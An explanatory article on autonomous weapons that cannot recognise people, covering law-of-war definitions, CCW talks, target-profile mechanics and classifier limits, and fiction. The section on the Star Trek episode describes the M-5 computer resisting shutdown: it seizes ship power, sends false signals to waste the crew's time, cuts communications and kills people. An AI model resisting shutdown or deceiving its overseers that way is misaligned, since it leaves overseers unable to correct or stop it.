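# Uncrewed weapons that cannot tell whether people are present

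## What does it mean for a weapon not to recognise that people are present?

An army activates a weapon that it has programmed to strike the kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over for transport. Civilians fleeing the fighting drive through the area in trucks of the same shape, and the weapon hits one of them. The example follows one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war.

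That weapon need not have malfunctioned. Its sensors measured a truck, its software matched the measurements to a stored pattern, and it fired. Its data contained nothing about who was in the truck. Here, a weapon "recognises" people when its software sorts some of its sensor data into a category for people and that category affects whether it fires. If either condition is not met, the weapon does not recognise people.

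Weapons that can fail in this way have existed for more than a century. States agreed rules for sea mines that explode on contact as early as 1907. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) dates radar-guided guns that detect and engage airborne threats to the early 1980s. Militaries have mostly used such guns against clearly military targets, such as missiles and warplanes, in places with few civilians. Sari, an international lawyer, expects that to change because machine learning lets a weapon pick out targets in busier surroundings, where there are more people it could fail to recognise.

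### Crew and control

An *uncrewed platform* is a ship, aircraft, vehicle or spacecraft with nobody aboard, whether a distant person steers it or its own software does. Having nobody aboard does not determine who picks the targets. The operator of a remotely operated drone may make every decision about targets and force, as A News points out in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

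The Phalanx gun is the reverse case, because the ship's crew may be standing a few metres away but picks none of the targets. The US Navy has had it in service on crewed ships since 1980. In Sari's account, the gun searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement.

The ICRC defines an *autonomous weapon system* as a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages (applies force to) one or more targets without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when sensor readings of heat, shape, speed, weight or sound fit a *target profile*, a general pattern that represents a kind of target. The person who activates it therefore cannot know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where, and much of the ICRC's argument rests on this uncertainty.

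This definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated a weapon is or whether it uses artificial intelligence. Mines meet it, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it), close-in guns like Phalanx, and active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles heading for a vehicle. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves, weapons that only lock on to a target somebody has already defined, and software that only advises a commander.

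People still make part of the choice. In the usual arrangement, as Sari describes it, an operator instructs the weapon to look for a category of target, such as vehicles that match certain parameters, and the weapon finds and attacks a particular one. In the truck case, a person has chosen the kind of truck to attack, but nobody has chosen or looked at this particular truck.

Military writers describe the human role in an attack in terms of a loop. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack before it happens. American policy also defines a similar category, the "semi-autonomous" weapon, which engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. With a human *on the loop*, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine attacks and nobody is in a position to intervene,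 as with a buried mine. Few weapons other than mines work this way. The ICRC reports that an operator who can intervene supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time.

A weapon still counts as autonomous when a person is on the loop, supervising it and able to override it. The US Department of Defense definition, quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), explicitly includes such weapons. The human role can also change during flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weapons that finish an attack alone after losing contact with their operators from weapons that run a whole engagement alone. If contact drops in the last seconds, a person has at least looked at the target, but will not see anyone who walks up to it afterwards.

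### Four ways to go unrecognised

A weapon's sensors can measure a truck accurately but give no information about any people aboard. That alone does not make killing them unlawful. Lundgren and Wood note that a weapon meant purely for objects can still be lethal by design, because its makers may intend it to destroy vehicles with crews, and the crew of an enemy tank is a lawful target. The problem is vehicles whose status changes. An army may requisition a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front. The ICRC counts that vehicle as a military objective only while the army uses it this way, but it looks the same when it carries a family the next morning.

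When people are near the target, a weapon can identify the target correctly and still kill a passer-by. The ICRC points out that civilian harm varies with the place and time of the strike, which the person activating the weapon may not know. The risk is greatest in cities, where soldiers and civilians live side by side and damage to power or water supplies harms people well beyond the blast. A strike can kill people even when nobody is aboard the target. Lundgren and Wood mention debris that falls on inhabited areas after a weapon has hit its target, and a missile interceptor can kill in this way even when it works as intended.

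Sensors may also detect people for whom the software has no category. The landmine is the crudest example, because the presence, proximity or contact of either a person or an object sets it off. More elaborate software may have a category for "person" but none for whether the law permits attacking that person. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base in wartime. If he intends to sell them, the law still protects him from attack. If he intends to help the other side, he is taking a direct part in the hostilities and is a lawful target while he does so. In both cases, a camera would record a man carrying a crate. It is hard to see what further measurement would determine his legal status, and the ICRC's view is that no formula can.

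Finally, software may correctly class someone as an enemy soldier but miss that the soldier has stopped fighting. Soldiers who are out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or shipwreck are *hors de combat*, and the law forbids attacking them. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. In sensor data, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder the rifle and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy line to get medical care. Even a white flag is ambiguous. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium interpret it as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a wish to negotiate.

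These failures would need different solutions. A better camera might detect the passer-by, but it will not show passengers behind steel or reveal a thief's motive.

Humans can also fail to recognise that people are present. A pilot cannot see through the roof of a truck, and the ICRC concedes that human decision-makers already find it hard to judge whether someone is a civilian. A serious case for autonomy therefore compares the weapon with soldiers as they actually are. It can also point to targets that suit machines, since Lundgren and Wood hold that machines identify vehicles and other platforms more reliably than they judge whether a person is a combatant. But an autonomous weapon changes when the human judgement is made. Someone who picks out a particular truck can look again before firing, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every truck that might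 turn up. After that, the only safeguard is a supervisor, if there is one, who might notice a wrong target in time.

### Overlooking people and meaning to kill them

Failing to recognise that people are present differs from deliberate killing. A weapon programmed to hunt people has to detect them to work. A commander who knows that the trucks carry refugees and activates the weapon to hit them also kills deliberately, whatever the software registers, because intention depends on the humans involved and not on the weapon's data. The surrendering soldier is harder to classify, because the user did mean the weapon to kill soldiers, but not one who was surrendering.

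Many cases fall between intention and honest surprise because someone was careless, and a gap in the weapon's data does not excuse a person who could have foreseen it. If a commander sets a weapon to attack a type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it, the ICRC classes the attack as indiscriminate. It takes the same view of a commander who has not found out what else might trigger the weapon, and likens using a weapon with unforeseeable effects to "blind firing".

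That judgement rests on *international humanitarian law*, the law of armed conflict, which limits whom and what a party to a war may attack, and how. It already applies to autonomous weapons, and three of its duties bear directly on unrecognised people. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects or people who are hors de combat. Proportionality forbids them to launch an attack if they should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. In the ICRC's reading, these duties fall on people, who cannot hand them to a machine. A person with no idea who might be in the trucks cannot meet any of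 these duties.

### Which weapons count

A rule about autonomous weapons binds only the weapons its definition covers, so states argue over the wording. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) find no universally accepted test for autonomy and note that most writers treat it as a matter of degree. A government can therefore choose a definition that suits it. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said in the same document that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. Neither a mine nor Phalanx would count as autonomous under that definition. Lundgren and Wood suspect the wording had a political purpose, and the ministry has since softened it. Similarly, China backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018 but tied its support to criteria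 that Hepworth and colleagues call technologically and logically implausible.

The broad definition also has problems. Lundgren and Wood adopt something close to it as a base, but object that on its own it groups together landmines, missiles that home in on radars and, taken literally, a chatbot that picks out foreign citizens online and sends them propaganda. They also note that a strict reader could argue that the definition excludes a malfunctioning weapon, because it no longer "can" select and engage targets. Their own version adds the words "if properly functioning" to keep broken weapons included. This matters here because a faulty sensor is an obvious reason a weapon might fail to detect people.

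Diplomats negotiating under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, worked in 2025 from a draft definition covering weapons that "select and engage" a target. Whether to add "identify" was among the most debated issues of that round, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Some delegations feared that the extra word would narrow the definition, presumably because a state could argue that an operator who has entered the shape of a truck has already identified the target. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair restored the word and added a clause to meet the objection. Under that clause, in the CCW expert group's *Rolling Text* of December 2025, a weapon still falls under the definition when a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

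The expert group adopted its final, non-binding text overnight into 5 September 2026. Lundgren and Wood quote its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect without an operator stepping in. Before the group adopted the definition, the chair gave an interpretation of it, which is recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript. Under that interpretation, the definition depends on what the system can do, and the group had declined proposals to base it on the system's purpose. A weapon also meets the definition if people specify only a class of targets and the system picks from that class. The chair distinguished this from a case in which the attackers themselves have identified a particular formation. On this reading, the weapon in the truck example meets the definition, even if its makers thought only of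 vehicles.

Lundgren and Wood object that this definition is far too broad, since falling debris makes almost any interceptor "capable of" killing. They would keep the word "lethal" for weapons designed to kill. Their narrower usage is probably clearer in a debate about machines that target people, but it does not suit the problem of unrecognised people because it would exclude the weapons whose designers never considered that anyone might be there.

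The wording may change again. In a working paper for the talks, the ICRC (2026) had urged states not to narrow the definition, because every later provision depends on it. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), lists the definition as a positive element of the final text, whereas Reuters, in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, reports a campaign group's complaint that the last hours of bargaining had diluted it. A News, in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), reports that in November the treaty's members gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

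## How has fiction pictured armed spacecraft without crews?

Science fiction has shown warships controlled by software since at least the 1960s. Most of these stories are about whether the machine will obey, and fewer are about whether it registers the people in its way. Three works come close to the second subject: Jack Campbell's novel *Leviathan* (2015), the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), and "The Stars at Night" (2022), an episode of the animated series *Star Trek: Lower Decks*. Sensors that cannot detect people play a small part in all three.

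### Warships with nobody aboard to overrule them

*Leviathan* belongs to a long series about an admiral called John Geary. Campbell is the pen name of John G. Hemry, a retired naval officer who writes about fleets as organisations with budgets, regulations and rival chains of command. Geary's side, the Alliance, has won a century-long war against the Syndicate Worlds, and its government has since begun secretly building twenty battleships and twenty battle cruisers without crews. When the novel opens, these "dark ships" have devastated the star systems Indras and Atalia, and Geary is chasing eight of them.

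Campbell blames the lack of crews. In the opening chapters, which appear online in Random House Books' *The Lost Fleet*, he writes that the dark ships "lacked human crews who could have overridden automated systems" once those systems developed faults or were sabotaged. He doesn't say which happened. Tanya Desjani, the captain of Geary's flagship, explains that software always had flaws and enemy hackers always added more, so the fleet kept humans in the loop as the only barrier that had proved reliable.

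A few pages later she considers a worse possibility, that somebody in the government ordered the attack on Indras as revenge for covert Syndicate operations during the peace. If she is right, the ships did what their makers wanted, and the missing crew matters for a different reason, because a crew might have refused the order, though it might also have obeyed.

Nothing in these chapters suggests that the dark ships cannot detect people. But someone has altered the Alliance's official software updates so that Alliance sensors, databases and communications delete every trace of the dark ships. Geary sends out a warning with a repair attached, and parts of the warning vanish on arrival. Captains then receive orders not to install the repair, sent in another admiral's name without that admiral's knowledge.

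Two destroyers with crews aboard, *Mortar* and *Serpentine*, stay at their post with shields up and weapons powered. The dark ships fire on them in passing. One destroyer explodes and the other breaks apart, and only a few escape pods get clear. The crews were alert, but all they knew about the space around them came through the altered software. Geary, a human supervisor of a kind, is so far away that the light takes nearly three hours to reach him, so he sees the attack only after it is over.

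The officials who had blinded their own side were best placed to prevent those deaths. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, Geary later tells one of them that the Syndicate could see its attackers at Indras perfectly well, and that the secrecy had hidden them only from the Alliance. The destroyers' captains might also have saved their ships by obeying Geary's order to leave. Desjani predicts that they won't obey, because they have orders to guard the spot and can see no reason to abandon it.

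The first scene contains another automated weapon. Ships in this universe arrive from faster-than-light travel with their crews too dazed to act for a few moments, so Geary's force has set its weapons to fire immediately on any dark ship within range. Under the ICRC's definition, that is an autonomous weapon system, since a person has chosen the category of target and the machine would pick the individual ship. Campbell treats it as ordinary competence and doesn't comment on it. The circumstances favour it, because the target profile is narrow, the targets carry nobody, and a human crew recovers within seconds. This detail doesn't fit a reading of the series as a plain warning against automation.

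The series comes closest to showing a machine that fails to take account of people when the dark ships attempt a rescue. Their designers modelled their tactics on Geary's battles, or on what Publishers Weekly's *Leviathan* (2015), a trade review, calls the Geary "of legend". When one dark ship is crippled, others fall back to cover it. Geary does the same in battle, TV Tropes explains, because there may be survivors to save. The dark ships have no crews, so the manoeuvre wastes time and gains nothing. The software copies what Geary did without his reason for doing it. The wiki describes a similar mistake, in which the dark ships abandon a battle they could have won because a regulation sends them home when their fuel falls below a certain reserve. Geary would have stayed the short time needed to finish. Both mistakes show that a rule can work well for years because the people applying it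 know what it is for, but neither shows how the software treats an enemy's crew.

Kat Hooper, reviewing the novel in Fantasy Literature's *Leviathan by Jack Campbell*, could not believe that the Alliance was unable to control its own software, since engineers can find a problem and fix it. Her objection has some force against the idea of a fleet that simply goes wrong, but less against the opening scenes, where Geary's side has a working repair for its sensors. He lacks the authority to make everyone install it, and he cannot tell who controls the dark ships.

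Hooper is more sympathetic to Geary's moral argument that people should pull the triggers because robots feel no remorse, and that people need to realise how horrible war is. On this view, even a dark fleet with perfect software would be a mistake. Goodreads' *Leviathan Quotes*, a collection of lines from the novel, includes the old saying that it is well war is so terrible, or people would grow too fond of it. In a passage from a later chapter, reproduced on LibraryThing's *Leviathan* page, a character blames engineers who are so thrilled to build something that they forget to ask whether they should.

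Campbell also presents the case for uncrewed ships, through the character who later attacks them most fiercely. In the first book of the series, according to TV Tropes, Desjani wishes the fleet had AI-controlled ships to serve as its rearguard. A rearguard stays behind so that others can escape, and its crew often dies, which is about as good a reason as any for removing the crew.

### A crew aboard, and no way to stop the machine

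In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer", the ship has people aboard, but they can do very little. D. C. Fontana wrote the episode from a story by the mathematician Laurence N. Wolfe. *Star Trek Re-Watch* (Myers and Atkinson, 2010) gives a full account of the plot. Starfleet orders Captain Kirk to reduce the crew of the starship *Enterprise* to twenty and install the M-5, a computer that its inventor, Richard Daystrom, designed to run the whole ship. In the first war game it reacts faster than any human crew could, and the ship's science officer, Spock, is impressed. Kirk half suspects that he distrusts the machine only because it threatens his job.

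Then the *Enterprise* meets the *Woden*, an old ore freighter that has no part in the exercise. M-5 readies torpedoes, Kirk tries and fails to take back control, and M-5 destroys the freighter. Nobody dies, because the *Woden* is a robot ship, according to the *Star Trek* fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha.

The first death comes when the crew try to unplug the computer. M-5 connects itself to the ship's main power source, and the connection incinerates an ensign called Harper. Daystrom says Harper happened to be in the way. If Daystrom is right, M-5 left Harper out of its calculations while it was connecting to the power source. But Daystrom is defending his life's work, and M-5 may have killed Harper to remove a threat.

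M-5 can tell where people are, so poor sensing does not explain the deaths that follow. Earlier, when it needed extra power, it shut off life support on decks that had no crew. Four starships then arrive to play the enemy in a second war game, with 1,600 people aboard by Kirk's count. M-5 mistakes the mock attack for a real one and responds with full force. It kills the entire crew of one ship, the *Excalibur*, including twelve in its first attack. That crew would be about 400 people if the four crews were of equal size, though Memory Alpha marks the figure as conjecture.

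The approaching ships behave like attackers because their captains are playing attackers. They are harmless only because of an agreement people made in advance, which M-5 does not take into account. In law-of-war terms, M-5 has misclassified the status of its targets, as the weapon in the truck example may do when a family is driving the truck.

The people aboard those ships come up only when Kirk mentions them. M-5 tells him that the ships attacked it, and that it must survive so that people need no longer risk death in space. Kirk replies that there were many men aboard. M-5 insists that it cannot murder, because murder breaks the laws of man and God. Kirk gets it to conclude that it already has, and it shuts itself down as a punishment. The exchange suggests that M-5 had a concept of murder and could apply it, but had never connected the ships it was shooting at with the crews inside them.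 Atkinson reasonably asks why nobody thought of talking to M-5 before it fired on them. Kirk's argument would not work on most weapons, because a target profile made of radar returns includes no concept of murder.

Almost everyone aboard tries to stop M-5. Kirk orders it disengaged. Spock and the engineer, Scott, cut its link to the ship's navigation, then discover that it has already rerouted the controls and is sending false signals through the old lines to waste their time. Daystrom, who might have built in an off switch, would rather protect his invention. Kirk cannot warn the other captains because M-5 also controls communications.

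Commodore Wesley, on one of the ships under attack, believes that Kirk is killing his people. He begs Kirk to stop and gets permission from Starfleet to destroy the *Enterprise*. Once M-5 is off, the *Enterprise* drifts with its shields down. Wesley has to decide whether the ship is helpless or a trap, and he prevents further deaths by holding his fire.

The episode understandably presents this as a triumph of compassion over logic, since Wesley looks again at a target he has permission to destroy, which an automated weapon might not do. Still, he had misread the situation as badly as M-5 had. Kirk admits afterwards that he was gambling, and says any other commander would have followed orders. If M-5 had been laying a trap, more crews would have died because of Wesley's mercy. Daystrom's argument also still holds. He wanted to keep people away from places where they die, and hundreds die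 here partly because Starfleet chose to test his computer against four crewed ships.

### The scan that only the crewed ship repeated

Fifty-four years later, *Lower Decks* returned to the same contest. *Below Deck with Lower Decks*, an article on the official *Star Trek* site, makes the comparison with M-5. Admiral Buenamigo wants to replace a whole class of crewed ships with the new Texas class, which needs nobody aboard. He has a good case, because one episode earlier he steered a Texas-class ship, the *Aledo*, by remote control to rescue the crewed *Cerritos* from an attack. Carol Freeman, captain of the *Cerritos*, challenges him to a race in which the two ships carry out a series of missions to planets in front of judges.

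At one of these planets, Tendi, an officer on the *Cerritos*, scans again to make sure and finds hints of life in the soil. By then the *Aledo* has left. Keiran McEwen describes the scene in a review for Phenixx Gaming and reads it as part of a story about AI taking over the jobs of humans, who can pick up on nuance.

Although the *Aledo* fires at nobody and overlooks life in the dirt rather than a person, this small scene matches the problem of unrecognised people more closely than anything in the two war stories. At this point no hacker has tampered with the *Aledo*, and it has not rebelled. It does the job the race requires, at the speed the race rewards, and leaves behind life that a second look would have found.

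Buenamigo and the other admirals could have prevented the mistake, but Buenamigo wants to make his name with these ships, and a delay would not help him. No one was aboard to feel uneasy about the first result. Still, this may prove less about crews than the episode implies. A programmer could have instructed the *Aledo* to scan twice, as Tendi does, and software doesn't skip steps because it is late or bored. But Tendi also wants to check when she is short of time. The designer of an uncrewed ship has to care that much about checking in advance, for every planet the ship will visit.

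The episode soon drops this idea for the more familiar one of machines that rebel because they have grievances and aims of their own. The Texas-class ships kill Buenamigo, bombard a space station and demand independence from the Federation, and a fleet of crewed ships comes to the rescue.

### Machines that look for people

Other writers have placed the fault in the weapons' purpose. Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers are automated warships that set out to exterminate life. They have to find living things in order to kill them, so a Berserker that overlooked people would be malfunctioning.

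In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), the United Nations side is losing a nuclear war when its engineers release small killing machines called claws. The early models spare anyone who wears an identification device, presumably because they have no other way of telling friends from enemies. The device shows only that the wearer belongs to the side that issued it, so a civilian without one has no protection, however obviously harmless. Automatic factories then keep improving the claws until humans cannot tell some of them from a wounded soldier or a child.

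In Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (also 1953), flying machines built to prevent murder learn from experience and come to define it too broadly. They extend it from the killing of people to the killing of animals and beyond, until they interfere with ordinary life. The machines do harm even though they overlook nobody, so the story is a useful check on the assumption that a weapon with a stricter rule for protecting life must be safer.

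Peter Watts's "Malak" (2010) goes furthest in reversing the usual roles. In most of the stories above, people die because nobody can overrule the machine. The main character of "Malak" is a drone whose new software weighs the likely civilian deaths and objects to attacks that would cause too many, but its human commanders overrule it and people die as a result.

### Do the stories inform the debate or distort it?

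Researchers disagree about how these stories affect real policy, partly because they have different stories in mind. An AI researcher who organised an open letter calling for the United Nations to regulate killer robots complains in *The Conversation* that almost all the films get them wrong. He objects to the evil, sentient humanoids of films from *Metropolis* (1927) to the *Terminator* series because they draw attention away from the much simpler machines that armies already use. He prefers films about armed drones, such as *Eye in the Sky* (2015). Yet he falls back on the imagery he criticises when he ends by urging readers to write to their politicians if they want to avoid "this Hollywood future".

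In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Jascha Bareis and Thomas Christian Bächle doubt that anyone can neatly separate fiction from reality. They argue that official definitions leave it unclear which machines count as autonomous weapons and what they can do, and that states keep much of the development secret. People fill the gaps with images, many from popular culture, of machines that replace humans or escape their control. Those images then affect investment, rivalry between states and government policy. Some planners use fiction deliberately. One form of "red teaming", a method for testing plans, uses imagined futures to inform real military decisions, much as war games have since at least the nineteenth century.

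Bareis and Bächle apply their argument to enthusiasts as well as alarmists. They treat the picture of a weapon that fights more ethically than soldiers do as another image that needs explaining, along with the clean, precise strike familiar from televised drone footage. They also find it inconsistent that many people demand close human control over autonomous weapons but worry much less about it for landmines, which can be just as harmful. One explanation they offer is that the world has had more time to get used to older weapons. Stories may also contribute, since it is hard to write a mine as a villain.

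All this makes it plausible that fiction influences the debate, but it doesn't establish how much. Bareis and Bächle trace how ideas circulate between laboratories, armies, newspapers and films, but they don't show that a particular film changed a particular vote. The essay in The Conversation cites a former CIA official who said that Russian spies used to watch each new James Bond film to see what technology was coming, which is evidence of curiosity more than of influence. *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, argues that the subject is no longer science fiction and that rules for such weapons are now an urgent matter for companies, armies and governments.

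The complaint about evil robots applies unevenly to the three main works discussed here. It fits the Texas-class rebellion well. It partly fits M-5, which has a survival instinct because Daystrom modelled it on patterns from his own mind. It hardly fits the two destroyers, whose crews die because officials hid something from them, or the planet that the *Aledo* leaves too early. A critic who dismissed the works for their plots would also lose these scenes. But a scene can show only that a failure makes sense, and an author can make a rare failure look inevitable. Accident reports and tests are needed to determine how often such failures happen.

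### Claims that evidence could check

All three stories treat a crew as a safeguard, but their plots support only a narrower version of that belief. Twenty people aboard the *Enterprise* could not switch off M-5, and the crews of *Mortar* and *Serpentine* died at their stations. Tendi and Wesley, who did better, could each observe the situation without relying on the faulty machine, had a moment to think, and controlled something that still worked. The number of people aboard or watching is therefore a poor guide to safety. A better test would be whether people in real incidents had these advantages, and whether they then caught the machine's errors more often than they added errors of their own.

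Whether machines misread context is easier to test. M-5 mistakes a war game for a battle, and the dark ships protect a wreck with nobody in it. A tester could show a recognition system the same ship or vehicle in a threatening situation and in a harmless one, and record whether the output changes. A fair comparison would test people on the same cases, since Wesley too was wrongly sure that he knew who was attacking him.

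These writers find it hardest to stick to the claim that harm needs no malice. M-5 wants to survive, somebody may have ordered the attack on Indras, and the Texas class rebels. The exceptions are Harper's death, if Daystrom is telling the truth, and the life in the soil. Applied to real weapons, the claim is that a weapon can kill people it never registered while its sensors and software work as designed and nobody involved wishes those people harm. An investigation would confirm this if it found that people had died, the machine had worked as designed, and nobody involved had wished them harm.

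## How does an autonomous weapon choose a target, and how can people be left out?

A pressure mine can work as its makers intended and still kill a person without detecting that a person is there. When something presses on the plate, a spring compresses, and the mine explodes if the load exceeds a set amount. The mechanism responds only to force, regardless of whether a person or an object applied it.

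In *Target Profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, Richard Moyes uses mines to explain how far more complicated weapons work. Both follow three steps. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, a machine compares the data with the weapon's target profile, and if they match, the weapon applies force there and then. In a mine, a plate is the sensor, a spring makes the comparison and the force is an explosion. A missile-defence gun uses a radar, a computer and a burst of shells.

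Moyes calls this the "sensor-analysis-force process". It runs over whatever area and period the user has allowed, without anyone looking at the data. Whether the analysis is as simple as the spring or involves many layers of software, people can affect the outcome only through the data.

### A place or a kind of thing

An artillery crew that shells a crossroads at noon chooses that place and time because somebody believes the enemy will be there. Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when". A person chooses the spot even if a computer does the aiming. The shell needs no description of its target and hits whatever is there. If the intelligence was wrong, or a bus has just pulled up, it kills the wrong people.

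With other weapons, the user specifies a kind of target, and sensor readings determine where and when the weapon applies force. Mines work this way, as do some torpedoes, most missile defences, and munitions that search for the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle.

Militaries have good reasons to want such weapons, which can attack a target whose exact location is unknown, react faster than a person could, and threaten an area for hours or years. Moyes adds that a weapon guided by a profile may strike more precisely, or with less force, than the alternatives. But the user has to judge in advance everything that might match the profile, as in the ICRC's truck example, whereas the artillery crew only had to find out about one crossroads at noon.

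### Ten kilograms and 150 kilograms

In Moyes's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under a load of more than 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150 kg. Nearly anyone who can walk, including a small child, is heavy enough to set off the anti-personnel mine, and so are cattle and cars. Almost everyone on foot is too light to set off the anti-vehicle mine, but buses and tanks both will.

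*Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), a podcast from the same organisation, gives real thresholds of 5 or 10 kg for mines meant for people and perhaps 30 to 50 kg or more for mines meant for vehicles. A vehicle mine that explodes at 50 kg would also explode under most adults, so diplomats discussing mine treaties have argued about sensitive fuzes.

Moyes draws the problem as two overlapping circles, one containing the things the user wants to hit and the other containing everything that matches the profile. For a torpedo tuned to the sound of one particular enemy warship, the circles nearly coincide. For an anti-personnel mine, the second circle is far larger, because enemy soldiers are only a few of the things that weigh more than 10 kg. The weapon has no information about which of the things matching its profile the user wants to hit, so it responds to all of them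 in the same way.

Designers can make the target profile narrower or wider, but either change can cause errors. A narrow profile misses real targets, such as a vehicle that doesn't match because it is at an unexpected angle or in the shade of a tree, an example given by Minor and colleagues. A munition worth hundreds of thousands of dollars may then fall to the ground unused. A wider profile would catch that vehicle, but also more vehicles that nobody meant to hit. Since a wasted weapon is expensive, its makers have a reason to accept a looser match, and Moyes says in the podcast that a close match isn't necessarily their main concern.

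Even a small mismatch between a weapon's target profile and the targets it is meant to hit matters more the longer the weapon operates, because each new object that passes its sensors could be something unintended that fits the profile.

### What heat, radar and sound leave out

The target profiles in most weapons describe large military objects by a few simple features. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that software often recognised tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emissions, and submarines by sound.

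An autonomous weapon can choose a target by its heat pattern, radar return or sound, which are properties of the object and do not show who is on board. The heat pattern of a truck comes largely from its engine and is much the same whether soldiers or refugees are inside. A radar return depends on the shape, material and movement of a hull, and a ship's sound comes from its propellers and machinery.

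A heat sensor may well detect a person standing outside the vehicle, near its warm engine. But if the target profile contains conditions only for the engine, the person's heat has no effect on the decision to fire. SIPRI found that the weapons then in service could not determine whether civilians were around a target. They distinguished between military and civilian objects only by ignoring whatever did not match their target profiles.

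SIPRI found one type of weapon, the robotic sentry gun, that used recognition software to detect human targets. The software could recognise a human but could not tell a soldier from a civilian. One retired model, Samsung's SGR-A1, could reportedly recognise arms held high as surrender. In *Targeting People*, a 2019 policy note for Article 36, Maya Brehm writes that such a weapon would use "proxy indicators", such as contours, features or gestures, in place of a person.

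Weather and background also affect how well a profile works. SIPRI cites a 2011 review that found recognition software performed reliably in good weather against a plain background, but made considerably more false detections in bad weather or clutter.

### Software that has to choose from a list

Engineers can specify a target's weight or speed directly. For subtler differences they can use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in labelled examples. In 2017 SIPRI saw this as a way to train weapons to distinguish a tank from a school bus, but reported that nobody had taken it beyond experiments. By 2026 the ICRC listed the rapid integration of AI into targeting among current military trends.

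A common kind of learned classifier gives an image one score for each class in its training data. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total, so that the results add up to 100%. For example, if a classifier with only three classes gives an image scores of 2 for "tank", 1 for "troop carrier" and 0 for "missile launcher", the percentages are 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. An image that resembles none of the three classes can therefore be rated 67% tank.

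The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes how traditional classifiers put every input into one of the classes they were trained on, even if it belongs to none of them. MSTAR, a widely used set of radar images, contains ten types of military vehicle and no buses. A plain classifier trained only on MSTAR would have to label a school bus as one of those military vehicles.

Researchers study this problem as *open-set recognition*, which means classifying familiar things correctly while rejecting unfamiliar ones. The simplest method rejects any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. According to the survey, the task is difficult because no training set covers the enormous range of unfamiliar things.

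Newer models that connect images with text have the same problem. Their training data include most kinds of object, but the user still gives them a list of labels, and they pick the one that best fits the image. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested six such classifiers on 50,000 photographs. They showed each photograph twice, once with its correct label on the list and once with that label removed, so that every answer in the second round was wrong. They checked whether the models' confidence separated the right answers from these wrong ones.

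When the threshold was low enough to keep 95% of the models' right answers, roughly half of the answers it kept were wrong. Making 95% of the kept answers right required a threshold so strict that it discarded about nine in ten of the right answers. The raw similarity scores worked even worse than the percentages. Adding more labels to the list did not help either, because the models then chose the wrong label more often.

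These were everyday photographs, and Miller and colleagues removed the correct label half the time, which is harsher than many real settings. We can therefore learn little about any weapon from the exact figures. The experiment does show that high confidence is weak evidence that the object was on the list.

Software that searches a whole scene usually has a "background" category for everything it is not looking for. It may put a person beside a tank in that category and report only the tank. A list of categories can also leave people out when the software mislabels a bus full of passengers as a military vehicle.

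A learned classifier may also rely on something other than the object. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on the MSTAR images, and it identified 99% of the test vehicles correctly. He then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network again. It still identified 73% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around each vehicle had similar quirks in the training and test images, and the network could identify most of the vehicles from those quirks alone.

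Shaya trained a network on two simple landscapes from a newer set covering 40 models of civilian vehicle, then tested it on three landscapes that were more cluttered. Accuracy fell from 97% to 23%. It rose to 31% when the network saw only the vehicle, so the unfamiliar background had been misleading it. Telling 40 models apart is much harder than telling a tank from a bus, and a weapon might need only the easier distinction, but accuracy in one landscape is still a poor guide to accuracy in another.

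Gaps in the training data can bias a network towards the categories the data cover best. Shaya trained his network on images of most vehicle models from the same downward angle as the test, but on images of a few models only from an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those few correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no model had images from the test angle. In most of the errors, it mistook them for models that had images from the test angle. An army is likely to have more pictures of enemy tanks than of local buses, and a network trained on them might be biased towards the label "tank" for similar reasons, though Shaya did not test this.

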